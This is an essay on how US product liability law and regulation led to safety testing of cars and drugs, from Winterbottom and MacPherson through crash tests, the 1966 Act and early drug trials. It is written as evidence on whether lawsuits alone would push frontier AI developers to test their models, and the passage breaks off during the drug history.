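# How Long Liability Took to Produce Safety Testing of Cars, Drugs and Consumer Products, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

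## What are liability and systematic safety testing, and how could one produce the other?

Product liability is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Systematic safety testing is the practice of repeatedly testing every new model or product for danger, by a set method, before it goes on sale. Liability might be expected to lead to testing, because a company that must pay for injuries has a motive to look for their causes beforehand. In the United States, however, the two arrived far apart. From 1916 an injured motorist in New York could sue the maker of a defective car even if a dealer had sold it, but no law required a manufacturer to crash a car before selling it until the late 1960s. The length of the gap for drugs and household goods, and how much of the eventual testing came from lawsuits, are evidence about whether the threat of lawsuits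 alone would lead developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to test those models for dangerous capabilities.

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) describes the two main rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the standard set by the court. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Strict liability for products is slightly narrower, because the injured person must still show that a defect in the product caused the injury. An older doctrine, privity, limited claims under both rules. A buyer could sue only the direct seller, so a shop's customer usually had no claim against the manufacturer.

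"Testing" covers several practices that began decades apart. A firm may test occasionally, after a complaint or for an advertisement, without having to test the next model. It may test routinely, putting every model through the same trials in its own laboratory, where it sets the pass mark and keeps the results. In independent testing, an outside body chooses the method and judges the result, but it often buys the product in a shop and so reports on dangers that customers already face. Finally, a statute or a regulator may require the test. The strictest form of this is premarket approval, under which a firm may not sell a product until an authority has accepted its evidence.

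### From the mail coach to strict liability

An accident on a Missouri farm in 1888 shows what privity meant in practice. According to *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010), a new threshing machine had run without trouble for two days of use when its cylinder flew apart. A piece struck a man named Heizer, who was feeding in the grain, and he later died. His widow sued the manufacturer and lost in the Missouri Supreme Court in 1892. Heizer had no contract with the manufacturer because the farmer had bought the machine, and the court did not think a thresher was "inherently dangerous" in the way that a poison was. Missouri did not adopt strict liability until 1969.

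The general law moved in these steps:

| Year | Case or text | Facts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 | *Winterbottom v. Wright* (England) | A mail coach broke down and injured its driver, who sued the contractor responsible for the coach | The driver lost, having no contract with the contractor |
| 1852 | *Thomas v. Winchester* (New York) | A supplier labelled a poison, belladonna, as dandelion extract, and it reached a customer through two dealers | The customer won, because the mistake put life in imminent danger |
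| 1916 | *MacPherson v. Buick* (New York) | A wooden wheel collapsed on a car that the driver had bought from a dealer | The maker owed a duty of care to users as well as to its direct buyer |
| 1944 | *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (California) | A bottle exploded in a waitress's hand | The waitress won under negligence; Justice Roger Traynor, concurring, argued for liability without it |
| 1960 | *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (New Jersey) | A new car veered into a wall, apparently because its steering failed | The maker had to pay for breach of an implied warranty, without proof of negligence |
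| 1963 | *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (California) | A power tool threw a piece of wood at the head of a man whose wife had bought it for him | Traynor, now writing for the court, held the maker strictly liable in tort |
| 1965 | Section 402A, *Restatement (Second) of Torts* | The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a model statement of the rule | State courts had a ready text for strict liability and many adopted it |

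*Winterbottom* was an odd foundation for a rule that protected manufacturers, because the defendant in that English case had not made the coach. Cardozo (1916) pointed this out in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, the opinion that rejected the rule in New York. He kept the old requirement that the danger be serious but applied it to a wider class of things. Under *MacPherson*, a manufacturer must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use it. Courts in most other states adopted this position over the next thirty years or so.

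Even after 1916, an injured driver had to prove that the manufacturer had been negligent. Time magazine, reporting in the 1960s on an early trial over the Chevrolet Corvair, explained that this was hard because only the manufacturer knew all the technical facts. Strict liability removed the need to prove negligence, in New Jersey in 1960 and in California in 1963. Anyone who treats the half-century of cars sold without compulsory crash tests as evidence against liability has to consider that this stronger form of it was only a few years old when Congress stepped in. The duty to design a car that protects its occupants in a crash came even later.

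Time traced the pressure for the strong form of liability to the 50,000 Americans who were dying in car accidents each year. Drake attributes its slow arrival mainly to legal education. Law schools changed what they taught in the early twentieth century, and the students of the 1920s were the senior judges and professors of the 1950s and 1960s. If Drake is right, the pace of liability law depended on how quickly the legal profession turned over as much as on how dangerous products were.

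### When courts began to expect tests

A duty to test appears in *MacPherson*. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company, a reputable supplier, and had left all testing of the wood to that firm. The dissenting judge thought this reasonable. Imperial had supplied 80,000 wheels, none of which had been found to contain defective wood, and the car was moving at only eight miles an hour when the wheel gave way. Cardozo disagreed, holding that a car maker could not sell the finished product without putting its parts through "ordinary and simple tests", and that the more probable the danger, the more caution it owed.

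That duty was modest, covering flaws in individual parts but not the design of the car. Even for parts, inspection had limits. *Unmanageable Risks* (Clarke, 2005), a history of the case, uses a 1933 government bulletin on wood to show that fungus can weaken timber before an inspector can readily see any decay. A factory could inspect every wheel, satisfy a jury, and still ship some bad ones.

Cardozo's rule also depended on who would test the product last. In an earlier New York case over an exploding steam boiler, the maker escaped liability partly because the buyer had also tested the boiler. Motorists don't test their cars that way, so the duty fell on Buick.

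In 1973, a federal appeals court set out a much broader version of the duty in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an asbestos case. It held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to do research in proportion to the danger. By then Congress had already passed laws on cars, drugs and consumer products. In practice, neither version of the duty has ever let anyone sue a firm merely for skipping a test. A plaintiff must have been hurt and must show that a proper test would have revealed the danger. Many courts therefore treat a missing test as evidence of careless design or inadequate warning rather than as a separate wrong.

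### How a lawsuit could lead to a test

Buyers usually cannot see how dangerous a product is. If they could, they would pay more for a safe one, and makers would test their products even without liability. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, imagines an unsafe product that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Customers could use it for years without noticing the difference, so the maker's reputation would not suffer. Liability shifts the cost of those injuries to the maker.

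The plainest route from there to a test runs through expected damages. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes the firm's problem as choosing how much to spend on care, x, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending on care rises; q is the probability that a suit follows; h is the harm; and y is what the firm owns. If sued, the firm pays the smaller of h and y, because it cannot pay more than it has. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h. The firm's expected cost equals society's only when a suit always follows and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm spends too little on care.

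The choice of liability rule affects a firm's incentive to test. Under strict liability, a firm gains from any precaution that prevents injuries, even one that no outsider can observe. Under negligence, it gains only from precautions that courts count as part of due care, and Shavell notes that courts cannot count precautions they cannot observe. They could easily leave a firm's internal test programme out of the standard for this reason. Where courts do count testing, however, negligence can give a firm a stronger incentive to test than strict liability, because testing lets the firm avoid liability entirely instead of just reducing it.

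Lawsuits also expose internal documents. In discovery, the pre-trial procedure that American federal courts have used in its modern form since 1938, each side can demand the other's records and question witnesses under oath. An engineer's memo about a failing part may become an exhibit and then reach lawyers with similar clients. Fear of such disclosure gives a firm some reason to find and fix problems early, but also a reason to avoid putting them in writing.

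Liability could also lead to testing through publicity. In the Corvair trial that Time covered, the plaintiff wanted $400,000, which General Motors could easily afford. But scores of other suits were pending over a model line of more than 1.1 million cars, and a national magazine was describing the alleged rear-axle fault to potential buyers.

Insurers could in principle provide much of the pressure on manufacturers to test their products. An insurer that pays a manufacturer's damages can charge more, or refuse cover, if the manufacturer does not test. Insurers may not do this in practice. Geistfeld cites a US government study that found that liability premiums in the 1970s rarely reflected how dangerous the policyholder's products were. A manufacturer with such a policy would not lower its premium by testing.

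Industry custom is the slowest of these routes and perhaps the most durable. Courts often judge a firm's care by what others in the trade do, so once the leading companies test, a company that does not will look negligent. Where no company tests, the same comparison makes negligence harder to show, but courts can still find it. In 1932, in the *T.J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for sailing without working radio receivers, although most of the trade did not yet supply them.

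### One firm's decision

A hypothetical firm is about to sell a new electric heater. Its engineers estimate a one in ten chance that the design has a hidden fault. A faulty design would injure 100 people, with an average loss of $500,000 each, or $50 million in total. A $2 million test programme would certainly find the fault, and fixing it would cost almost nothing. Without the test, the expected harm is a tenth of $50 million, or $5 million. If the firm is strictly liable and every victim is fully compensated, it runs the test because $2 million is less than the $5 million it would expect to pay.

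If only one victim in four sues, the expected bill drops to $1.25 million and the firm saves money by skipping the test, though the heater is as dangerous as before. The test pays for itself only if at least 40 per cent of victims sue. Lower rates are plausible for minor injuries because of how American lawyers earn their fees. According to CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a plaintiff's lawyer commonly takes around a third of the award and gets nothing if the case is lost. A third of a $500,000 award will attract a lawyer, but a third of $6,000 for a burn probably will not cover the expert witness's fee.

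Proof of cause matters in the same way. If 60 per cent of the victims sue, but in half of those cases the fire has destroyed the heater and nobody can show what started it, only 30 per cent recover damages. The expected bill is then $1.5 million, and the firm does not test. Delay can also remove the incentive to test. Suppose the product were a chemical that made people ill after twenty years, and all of them sued and won. A firm that discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year would value that $5 million at about $1.9 million today, slightly less than the price of the test.

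Courts could correct for missing plaintiffs. Shavell shows that dividing damages by the probability that the injurer has to pay restores the incentive. In the one-in-four case, each successful victim would collect $2 million instead of $500,000. The multiplier does not help when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages. If the heater company owns only $15 million, the most it can expect to lose is a tenth of that, $1.5 million, and again it does not test.

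The trouble is worst for rare disasters. A 1 per cent chance of $500 million in harm and a 10 per cent chance of $50 million both have an expected cost of $5 million. A firm with $100 million in assets would pay $2 million for a test that prevents the smaller accident, but not for one that prevents the larger. It can lose at most $100 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of that loss is worth only $1 million to it.

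In all these cases the test at worst wastes the firm's money, but a test can also harm the firm by creating evidence. Suppose again that a quarter of the victims would recover, so the expected bill is $1.25 million. Suppose also that a redesign would prevent only 60 per cent of the injuries, leaving $20 million of harm if the design is faulty, and that someone offers the firm the test free of charge. If the test finds the fault, the firm improves the heater and sells it, and the remaining victims obtain the report through discovery and all win their cases. The expected bill is now a tenth of $20 million, or $2 million. The test would spare the public $3 million in expected harm but leave the firm $750,000 worse off, so a firm that looked only at its legal costs would decline it. Punitive damages, which courts may add when a company knowingly sells something dangerous, would make the firm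 more reluctant.

The law partly offsets this. Where courts enforce a duty to test, as Cardozo did, a maker can't easily defend itself by pleading ignorance, because failing to test is itself evidence of negligence. Under strict liability, what the maker knew is largely irrelevant to ordinary compensation. But the test report can still help a victim prove that the heater was defective and that it caused the fire, which are often the hard parts of the case.

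### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules, two of which apply to the heater firm discussed above. A firm may be unable to pay for the harm it does, and it may never be sued. Both favour regulation, because a rule binds the firm before anyone is hurt, regardless of the firm's assets.

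Another consideration is who knows more about the risk. A householder cutting down a tree knows far more about that tree than any agency could, which favours liability. But an authority with epidemiologists on its staff may know more than the company about a drug's side effects or a carcinogen. The last consideration, administrative cost, tends to favour liability, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check careful and careless parties alike.

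Shavell's formal model of 1983 includes a numerical example of the trade-off. Firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, but the regulator cannot tell them apart, so it sets a single standard requiring each to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than the standard alone when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65 per cent. At $60,000 and 50 per cent, the standard does better. In the first two cases, the best policy combines liability with a lower required minimum ($70 and $76 respectively), and the threat of suits leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than that. When incentives are as weak as in the $60,000 case, adding liability to the standard brings no benefit.

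Shavell suggested that actual law roughly follows this pattern. One reason to doubt this is that inability to pay sounds like a problem of small firms, yet the rules for cars and drugs fell heavily on some of the largest corporations in the country. Shavell replies that even a large firm can cause more harm than it can pay for, which is persuasive for a drug that millions of people take but much less so for a batch of bad wheels. Schwartzstein and Shleifer start from a different weakness, that courts and regulators both make mistakes about which precautions are worth taking. In their model, regulation can efficiently replace lawsuits altogether if the activity is valuable enough to society compared with the harm expected from too little care.

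According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), tort law works well for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing a rule for each would cost too much, but it works badly when the companies responsible are too poor to pay. These considerations conflict when an accident is extremely unlikely but would cause more damage than any company could pay for. Regulating against such an accident is expensive, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to test for it.

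## How did crash testing of cars become routine?

By Shavell's criteria, liability should have worked well for cars. Crashes were common, victims knew at once that they were hurt, and the big manufacturers could pay almost any judgment. Manufacturers started crashing their own cars decades before any law required it, but lawsuits played little visible part in that. Another half-century passed before every new model had to pass a crash test that measured the effects on occupants.

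### Crashing cars by choice

The first crash tests probably took place at General Motors (GM), which opened its proving ground at Milford, Michigan, in September 1924 (General Motors, *20 facts about Milford Proving Ground, GM's century-old test site*, 2024). The first barrier test there, in which engineers ran a car into a fixed obstacle, is usually dated to 1934, as in popular histories such as The News Wheel's *How Did Car Safety Crash Tests Originate?* Wilson (1970), in *State-of-the-Art*, a review for an engineering conference, writes that impact testing began "over 30 years ago", meaning before 1940. That is consistent with 1934 but does not confirm it.

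Those early tests can't have taught anyone much about injuries. Men rode on the running boards until seconds before the impact, according to Automotive Fleet's *90 Years of Safety Testing at GM's Milford Proving Ground* (2014), and Wilson writes that testers used to run cars into things and look only at the aftereffects. The methods improved. In *Development of crash research techniques at the General Motors proving ground*, the GM engineers Stonex and Skeels describe crashing cars into barriers and a tree, and rolling them over on level ground because earlier tests with ramps had been less repeatable. They also saw impressive potential in clearing obstacles from the roadside. That suited GM's general position in the 1950s, which was to prevent accidents rather than injuries and to leave the job to driving teachers, police and road builders, according to Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history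 for the US government.

The idea of protecting people inside the car came from medicine and aviation. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, studied people who fell from great heights and lived. In 1942 he concluded that a body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across it, and that better structures could save lives in aircraft and cars. He later directed crash injury research at Cornell's medical school. Some of the first data on cars came from the Indiana State Police, where a sergeant named Elmer Paul had begun recording how people died in survivable crashes.

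*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of the airbag, reports the main finding from 1952 that most fatal rural crashes involved someone being thrown out of the car, and that most of those who died inside it had hit a door, the steering assembly or the windscreen. For a larger study published in 1954, patrolmen and doctors in sample areas filled in detailed forms on every wreck for sixty days. The study found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Until then, many people had believed it was safer to be thrown clear.

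Manufacturers responded to the 1954 study by fitting stronger door latches, though no court or legislature had told them to. GM was the most reluctant to accept the research. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, suggested to a reporter that people were probably opening the doors themselves to get out quickly. Ford and Chrysler together gave Cornell's project $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half its budget, while GM at first refused to contribute.

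Other researchers were also crashing cars by then, with funding from different sources. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory recorded its crashes with high-speed cameras and electronic instruments. An insurer sponsored the 1953 report described in The Henry Ford's *Automobile Crash Safety Research* (1953). The US Air Force paid for crash tests at the universities of California and Minnesota because car crashes were the main reason its personnel were admitted to its hospitals.

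Ford began its own crash research in 1951 under Alex Haynes, a safety engineer from the aviation industry. In 1955 the company compared 81 cars that had seat belts with 81 that did not, matching them by make, weight, type of accident and impact speed. It found about 60 per cent less injury in the cars with belts. That September it launched its 1956 models with a campaign for "Lifeguard" design. The campaign opened with a safety forum, to which Ford invited DeHaven and other medical pioneers. Stronger door latches and a deep-centred steering wheel were standard on the new models, and belts and padding were optional. Ford set aside a third of its advertising budget for safety, and on live television a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

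Chevrolet outsold Ford that winter, and by March 1956 Ford had new advertisements without the safety theme. Many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Ronan disputes this with good evidence. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 per cent in 1955 to 28.4 per cent in 1956, while the whole market shrank. About 45 per cent of Ford's buyers ordered the padding, and by Ford's count one in seven ordered belts. The campaign may not have sold many extra cars, but these figures give no sign that it drove buyers away.

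A draft report from 1955 suggests that the law could also discourage a safety device. A committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, chaired by Gandelot, wrote it to oppose seat belts. The report concluded, among other things, that fitting belts or even offering them would not be "legally justifiable" until someone had shown that belts did not themselves injure people in major collisions. A firm can fear being sued for installing a device more than for leaving it out. Here the fear may have been a pretext, and it had little effect. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, the association never published it, and all the major manufacturers offered belts as an option by the end of the year.

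By the early 1960s, GM had a modern crash laboratory. From late 1962 it used a sled that reproduced the deceleration of a crash. It tested complete cars loaded with dummies as well as single parts such as door locks. *Crash Research for Vehicle Safety* (1964) compares the sled's results with those of the "classical barrier impact test", so barrier tests were already established. Stack's *The Evolution of Vehicle Safety and Crashworthiness*, written for GM, adds that cadaver tests from 1963 showed how much more force a chest could withstand if the steering wheel spread the load. This was serious research, but GM was still free to decide which models to test, what result was good enough and whether to tell anyone outside the company.

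### Why lawyers rarely sued over the second collision

A crash that hurts someone usually involves two collisions. The car hits something, and an instant later the occupants hit the inside of the car. Albaum thinks William Haddon and James Goddard, both public health physicians, may have coined the term "second collision". They argued that a car may seldom cause the first collision, but it is involved whenever the second one injures an occupant. A car's crashworthiness is how well it protects people in the second collision.

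In principle, an occupant could sue over a badly designed interior. In *Automobile Design* (1965), an article for lawyers, the then little-known attorney Ralph Nader argued that rulings such as *MacPherson* and *Greenman* had removed most of the legal obstacles, but that lawyers had not brought the cases. Trial lawyers had assumed for too long that the driver was to blame for both the accident and the injury. To sue the manufacturer, they needed to investigate the scene and find out what engineers had known when they designed the car. Few lawyers knew where to find this information or how to question a manufacturer's employees, and by the time anyone thought to examine the car, a tow truck had often taken it to the scrapyard.

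Two cases persuaded Nader that this could be done. The first, tried in South Carolina in 1963, concerned a 17-year-old girl who was riding in a 1949 Ford when it hit another car at 20 to 25 miles an hour. The impact threw her onto the gear lever, which pierced her back and left her paraplegic. Her lawyers showed that the lever's knob was thin plastic, that nothing stopped it sliding down the lever, and that other manufacturers had secured theirs better. One of their main experts was John Moore, who had directed the Cornell project after DeHaven. The jury found against Ford and cleared the other driver. The following year, a Texas jury found against GM over an ignition switch that let a driver take out the key with the engine running and the car in gear. The plaintiff used GM's own patents to show that the company knew it should allow for human error.

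These cases are good evidence that publicly funded research could be used in court, but they also show how slowly this happened. South Carolina's supreme court ruled on the gear lever in 1969, twenty years after the car's model year.

Nader also made the law sound more settled than it was. Commons (1967), in *Manufacturer's Liability for an "Uncrashworthy" Automobile*, counted at least five obstacles to establishing that a manufacturer had any duty of care in such a case. Some courts, for instance, held manufacturers responsible only for a product's intended use, which does not include crashing. Judges were also wary of second-guessing engineers. Haase (1975), in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, cites a 1936 decision that dismissed a complaint about a brake design as little more than a claim to know more about building cars than the manufacturer did. A ruling against a design also affects more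 cars than a ruling against a faulty wheel, because it applies to every car built to that design.

### The Corvair, *Evans* and *Larsen*

The best-known suits of the period concerned the first collision. Plaintiffs brought more than a hundred over the Chevrolet Corvair, more than thirty of them in Los Angeles. Nearly all alleged that the 1960 to 1964 models were unstable and dangerous to handle. GM denied negligence but settled the first case to reach trial, in June 1964, for $70,000 after three days. At the next trial, the one in San Jose that Time covered, the racing driver Paul O'Shea testified that the car was unsafe, and Stirling Moss, also a racing driver, testified that it was safe. The jury found for GM in August 1965.

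GM had meanwhile redesigned the Corvair's rear suspension for the 1965 models. Nader speculated that the suits had played a part, since the new design was no innovation and GM had known of it for years. His guess is reasonable, but he had no statement from GM to support it, and the timing is only weak evidence for it. The 1965 cars were in the motoring press by October 1964, four months after the settlement, and manufacturers finalize designs well before a car appears, so any influence must have come from suits filed earlier. Even if Nader was right, the suits improved the handling of one model and gave GM no particular reason to crash-test the others.

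In 1966, a federal appeals court considered in *Evans v. General Motors* whether carmakers had to protect people in collisions. A man had died when another car struck his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon from the side. His car had an X-shaped frame with no rails along its sides, while some other models had a frame that ran all the way round. The court held that a manufacturer only had to make a car fit for its intended purpose, which did not include collisions. It said that any requirement to make cars safe in collisions should come from the legislature.

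A different federal appeals court disagreed two years later. In *Larsen v. General Motors*, a head-on crash had driven the steering shaft of a 1963 Corvair back into the driver's head. According to Hoenig's *Resolution of "Crashworthiness" Design Claims* (1981), the court reasoned that collisions were a "frequent and inevitable contingency of normal automobile use", so a manufacturer had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of injury in them. The manufacturer would pay only for the extra harm the defective design caused, and did not have to build a car that was crash-proof or could float.

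Courts in other states then had to choose between the two rulings. Maryland's intermediate appeals court followed *Evans* in 1974, but three months later the state's highest court chose *Larsen*. New York's highest court had already moved to *Larsen* the year before. By the mid-1970s, courts were turning away from *Evans*, but even where *Larsen* prevailed, manufacturers could learn little from it about how to test, because it set no crash speed, type of barrier or limit on the force to a passenger's head. Hoenig complained that nobody can redesign cars from accident to accident and that manufacturers need to know in advance what the law expects.

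### How the 1966 Act came about

President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, two years before *Larsen*. Cars are therefore a censored case for crash protection, because the statute arrived before anyone could observe what liability would have done alone.

Lawsuits may still have helped to produce the statute. A paper on the website of Decof, a law firm with an obvious stake in the matter, credits 1960s court cases with exposing dangerous designs. Its main example, *Larsen*, came too late to influence the Act, so the Corvair suits are a better candidate. According to The Pop History Dig, the magazine article "The Corvair Tragedy" so angered the publisher Richard Grossman that he commissioned a book on car safety from Nader. *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965 and opened with the Corvair.

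GM then made the suits far more important by hiring private detectives to find out whether Nader was working for the Corvair plaintiffs. The detectives also pried into his politics, his friendships and why he was unmarried. GM admitted the investigation in March 1966, and its president apologised at a televised Senate hearing. *A Moment in Time*, an official history (Weingroff, 2021), reports that when the committee's staff director learned that men had followed Nader into a Senate building, he told the chairman, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

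The final law was stronger than Johnson's first proposal. Under his bill of 2 March 1966, the government could have set standards only if it found, after two years, that the existing ones were inadequate. The Act required the government to set standards, the first by 31 January 1967. The scandal probably accounts for some of this change, but before hearings on the bill began, two powerful senators had already said they would push for compulsory standards.

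The campaign for a car safety law began years before the Corvair. In late 1955, the American Medical Association urged the president to seek a national body to "approve and regulate automobile construction". Congressman Kenneth Roberts held hearings on traffic safety in 1956 and, after eight years, obtained a law on safety equipment for cars bought by the federal government. States also began to act. After New York passed a law on seat belt anchorages, manufacturers fitted them to all their 1962 models, and front belts became standard in 1964. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened his hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before Nader's book. Annual road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966.

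Albaum concludes that the movement grew out of medical and engineering research. He had worked for an insurer, and the insurers' safety institute supported his study, so he had reason to emphasise the kind of research insurers had helped pay for. But the dates support his conclusion. Without the Corvair suits, Congress would probably still have passed a law, perhaps a year or two later and perhaps a weaker one. Nader had written that manufacturers fear lawsuits partly because the suits alert people who favour regulation, and in 1966 that effect seems to have mattered more than any damages GM had paid.

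### What the standards made manufacturers do

Haddon became the first head of the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). He had less than five months to issue the first standards and had to base them on existing ones, mostly the government's rules for its own cars. Nader complained that they merely reflected what the manufacturers wanted. Most took effect on 1 January 1968, and many dealt with single parts such as padding, door locks and seat belts. Only two of the first set, No. 204 on steering columns and No. 301 on fuel tanks, involved crashing a whole car into a barrier. The table compares them with the government's two later frontal tests, which used dummies.

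| Test | Crash | What it checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard No. 204 | 30 mph into a barrier | How far the steering column moves back towards the driver | 1968 |
| Standard No. 301 | 30 mph into a barrier | How much fuel leaks | 1968 |
| Published crash ratings | 35 mph into a barrier | Forces on dummies' heads, chests and thighs, with no pass mark | Results from 1979 |
| Standard No. 208, automatic protection | 30 mph into a barrier | The same forces, with legal limits | Phased in from model year 1987 |

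Under the Act, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The agency buys some cars and tests them. The fuel standard at first covered only frontal crashes, so it did nothing about cars such as the Ford Pinto that could catch fire when hit from behind. It applied to rear crashes only from the 1977 models onward.

The steering column is the best example of what the law achieved. Commons noted that collapsible columns became standard on most 1967 models only after the hearings, when legislation was inevitable. The threat of a rule was enough to make manufacturers install them. *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness*, written for NHTSA by Hollowell and Hackney, reports an estimate that improved steering assemblies had saved about 22,000 lives by 1990. The agency was judging its own work, and the total includes cars that had the equipment before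 the rule applied. The standard was in force before the court in *Larsen* decided that a driver could sue over a steering shaft thrust into his head.

### Twenty years over a dummy

Regulation was much slower when the agency tried to protect the whole occupant. Haddon knew that few people fastened their seat belts (about a fifth of motorists, according to an agency summary). As a public health doctor, he preferred measures that work without anyone's cooperation, such as chlorinated water, and the airbag seemed likely to be one. In January 1968, engineers from Ford and its supplier Eaton reported on 42 sled tests of airbags and one barrier crash. An Eaton spokesman hoped to have airbags ready in three or four years, but a Ford spokesman thought ten more likely.

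The agency planned to limit the forces that a crash could exert on a dummy, which made the dummy part of the law. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the limits, with airbags or otherwise, as long as the protection did not rely on occupants buckling up. In 1972, in a suit brought by Chrysler, a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule because the Act required an "objective" test and the agency had not specified the dummy closely enough for different laboratories to be sure of getting the same result.

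According to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the ruling left in place one alternative that did not depend on the dummy. This was a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. It appeared on 1974 models, and motorists hated it. Safety advocates estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned the agency from requiring it. The same law barred any belt warning that buzzed for more than eight seconds.

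The rule then changed with each administration. The Carter administration issued a new version in 1977, and the Reagan administration withdrew it in 1981. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons for dropping it. The lawsuit brought testing closer, but the insurers were asking a court to make a regulator follow its own statute, not bringing a tort claim for an injured client.

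The following year, the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic protection from model year 1987, using either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. By model year 1990, every new car had to keep the forces on its dummies within the limits in a 30 mph frontal crash. By Albaum's account, airbags won out over automatic belts because buyers thought airbags were safer, which is hard to reconcile with the old belief that safety does not sell.

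A defender of liability can fairly point out that regulators took more than twenty years after the Act to enforce a test with dummies, which makes the slowness of the courts seem less damning. More courts were following *Larsen* in those same years, and manufacturers had to reckon with suits over crash protection whatever happened to the rule. GM offered airbags as an option in 1974, when no rule in force required them. But it did so after years of government pressure and its own research, so the courts don't deserve all the credit.

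### Recalls and published ratings

The agency lost six of the ten cases that challenged its rules between 1968 and 1978. According to Mashaw and Harfst, judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology worked, which was hard to provide when a rule was meant to introduce something manufacturers were not yet selling. For recalls, the same judges only required the agency to show that a safety-related part had failed more than a handful of times, even if nobody had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, while no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986.

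Mashaw and Harfst call product liability the common-law counterpart of the recall. Both deal with cars already on the road, and both suited a legal culture more comfortable correcting a proven failure than ordering a precaution. Recalls were a poor substitute for crash tests. A government survey published in 2008 attributed only 2.4 per cent of crashes to the condition of the vehicle, and a recall for a bad brake hose does nothing for people whose car protects them badly in a crash caused by another driver's mistake. The retreat to recalls also makes it harder to judge what the standards achieved. Mashaw and Harfst report that, according to the agency's own research, much of the fall in death rates since 1966 would have happened without new safety technology.

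The agency had more success with a test that carmakers did not have to pass. In 1978, under a 1972 consumer information law, it began crashing new cars at 35 mph and publishing the readings from the dummies. A crash at that speed involves about a third more energy than one at 30 mph. The key figure was the Head Injury Criterion, a score calculated from how violently the dummy's head decelerates. Volvo had long advertised safety, but its 1979 model got a poor driver score of 1,782 because the seat belt reeled out too far and let the dummy's head hit the steering assembly. Volvo changed the design, and its 1982 model scored 550.

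Fewer than a quarter of the cars tested in 1979 stayed within the limits of the later dummy standard at this higher speed. By 1992 more than 60 per cent did. Some of that improvement must be due to the compulsory test, which began with the 1987 models. But Volvo had fixed its belts five years earlier, after the government published the results, although no rule required it to.

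## How did clinical trials of new drugs become compulsory?

In 1938, thirty years before the first federal crash tests, the United States began requiring drug makers to produce evidence that a new product was safe before selling it. Customers had been able to sue drug makers since *Thomas v. Winchester* in 1852, but carmakers only since *MacPherson* in 1916. Yet the law still did not require animal tests in the autumn of 1937, when a company in Tennessee sold a medicine that nobody had tried on an animal.

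### Testing by choice

Some manufacturers tested drugs on animals long before they had to. In the 1890s Parke-Davis of Detroit was using animals to check medicines such as digitalis, a heart drug made from foxglove, whose strength varied from batch to batch. In Germany in the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk of IG Farben found that a red dye called Prontosil saved mice from streptococcal infections. French scientists soon showed that its active ingredient was a cheap chemical, sulfanilamide. Animal tests helped firms find new drugs and sell them at a reliable strength, but were less useful to a firm that only mixed and bottled known drugs.

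Doctors provided the closest thing to independent testing. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by Junod, a historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the council that the American Medical Association (AMA) set up in 1905 to evaluate drugs for a fee. The association's laboratory checked what was in each product, and the council judged whether it was safe and, roughly, whether its advertised benefits were plausible. Approved drugs could carry a seal, and the association's journal accepted advertisements only for them.

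The seal gave companies a commercial reason to submit their drugs, but the council could not demand clinical studies and could not afford to fund them. Companies could also sell drugs without the seal. A liquid form of sulfanilamide went on sale in 1937 although the AMA had never approved one, according to Appalachian History (2019). The AMA ended the scheme in 1955, and its advertising revenue then grew rapidly.

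Tort law itself was an obstacle to trials on patients. As late as 1934, state courts expected doctors to keep to accepted methods and tended to treat experiments as malpractice, even though many accepted methods had never been rigorously tested. In 1935 Michigan's supreme court accepted that medicine needed "a certain amount of experimentation", but required that the patient consent and that the doctor not stray too far from normal practice. Junod thinks therapeutic experiments did not become established until courts took this view. If so, the law was discouraging doctors from testing drugs while giving manufacturers a reason to test them. But two state rulings are weak evidence for this, and doctors also lacked a good method for testing drugs.

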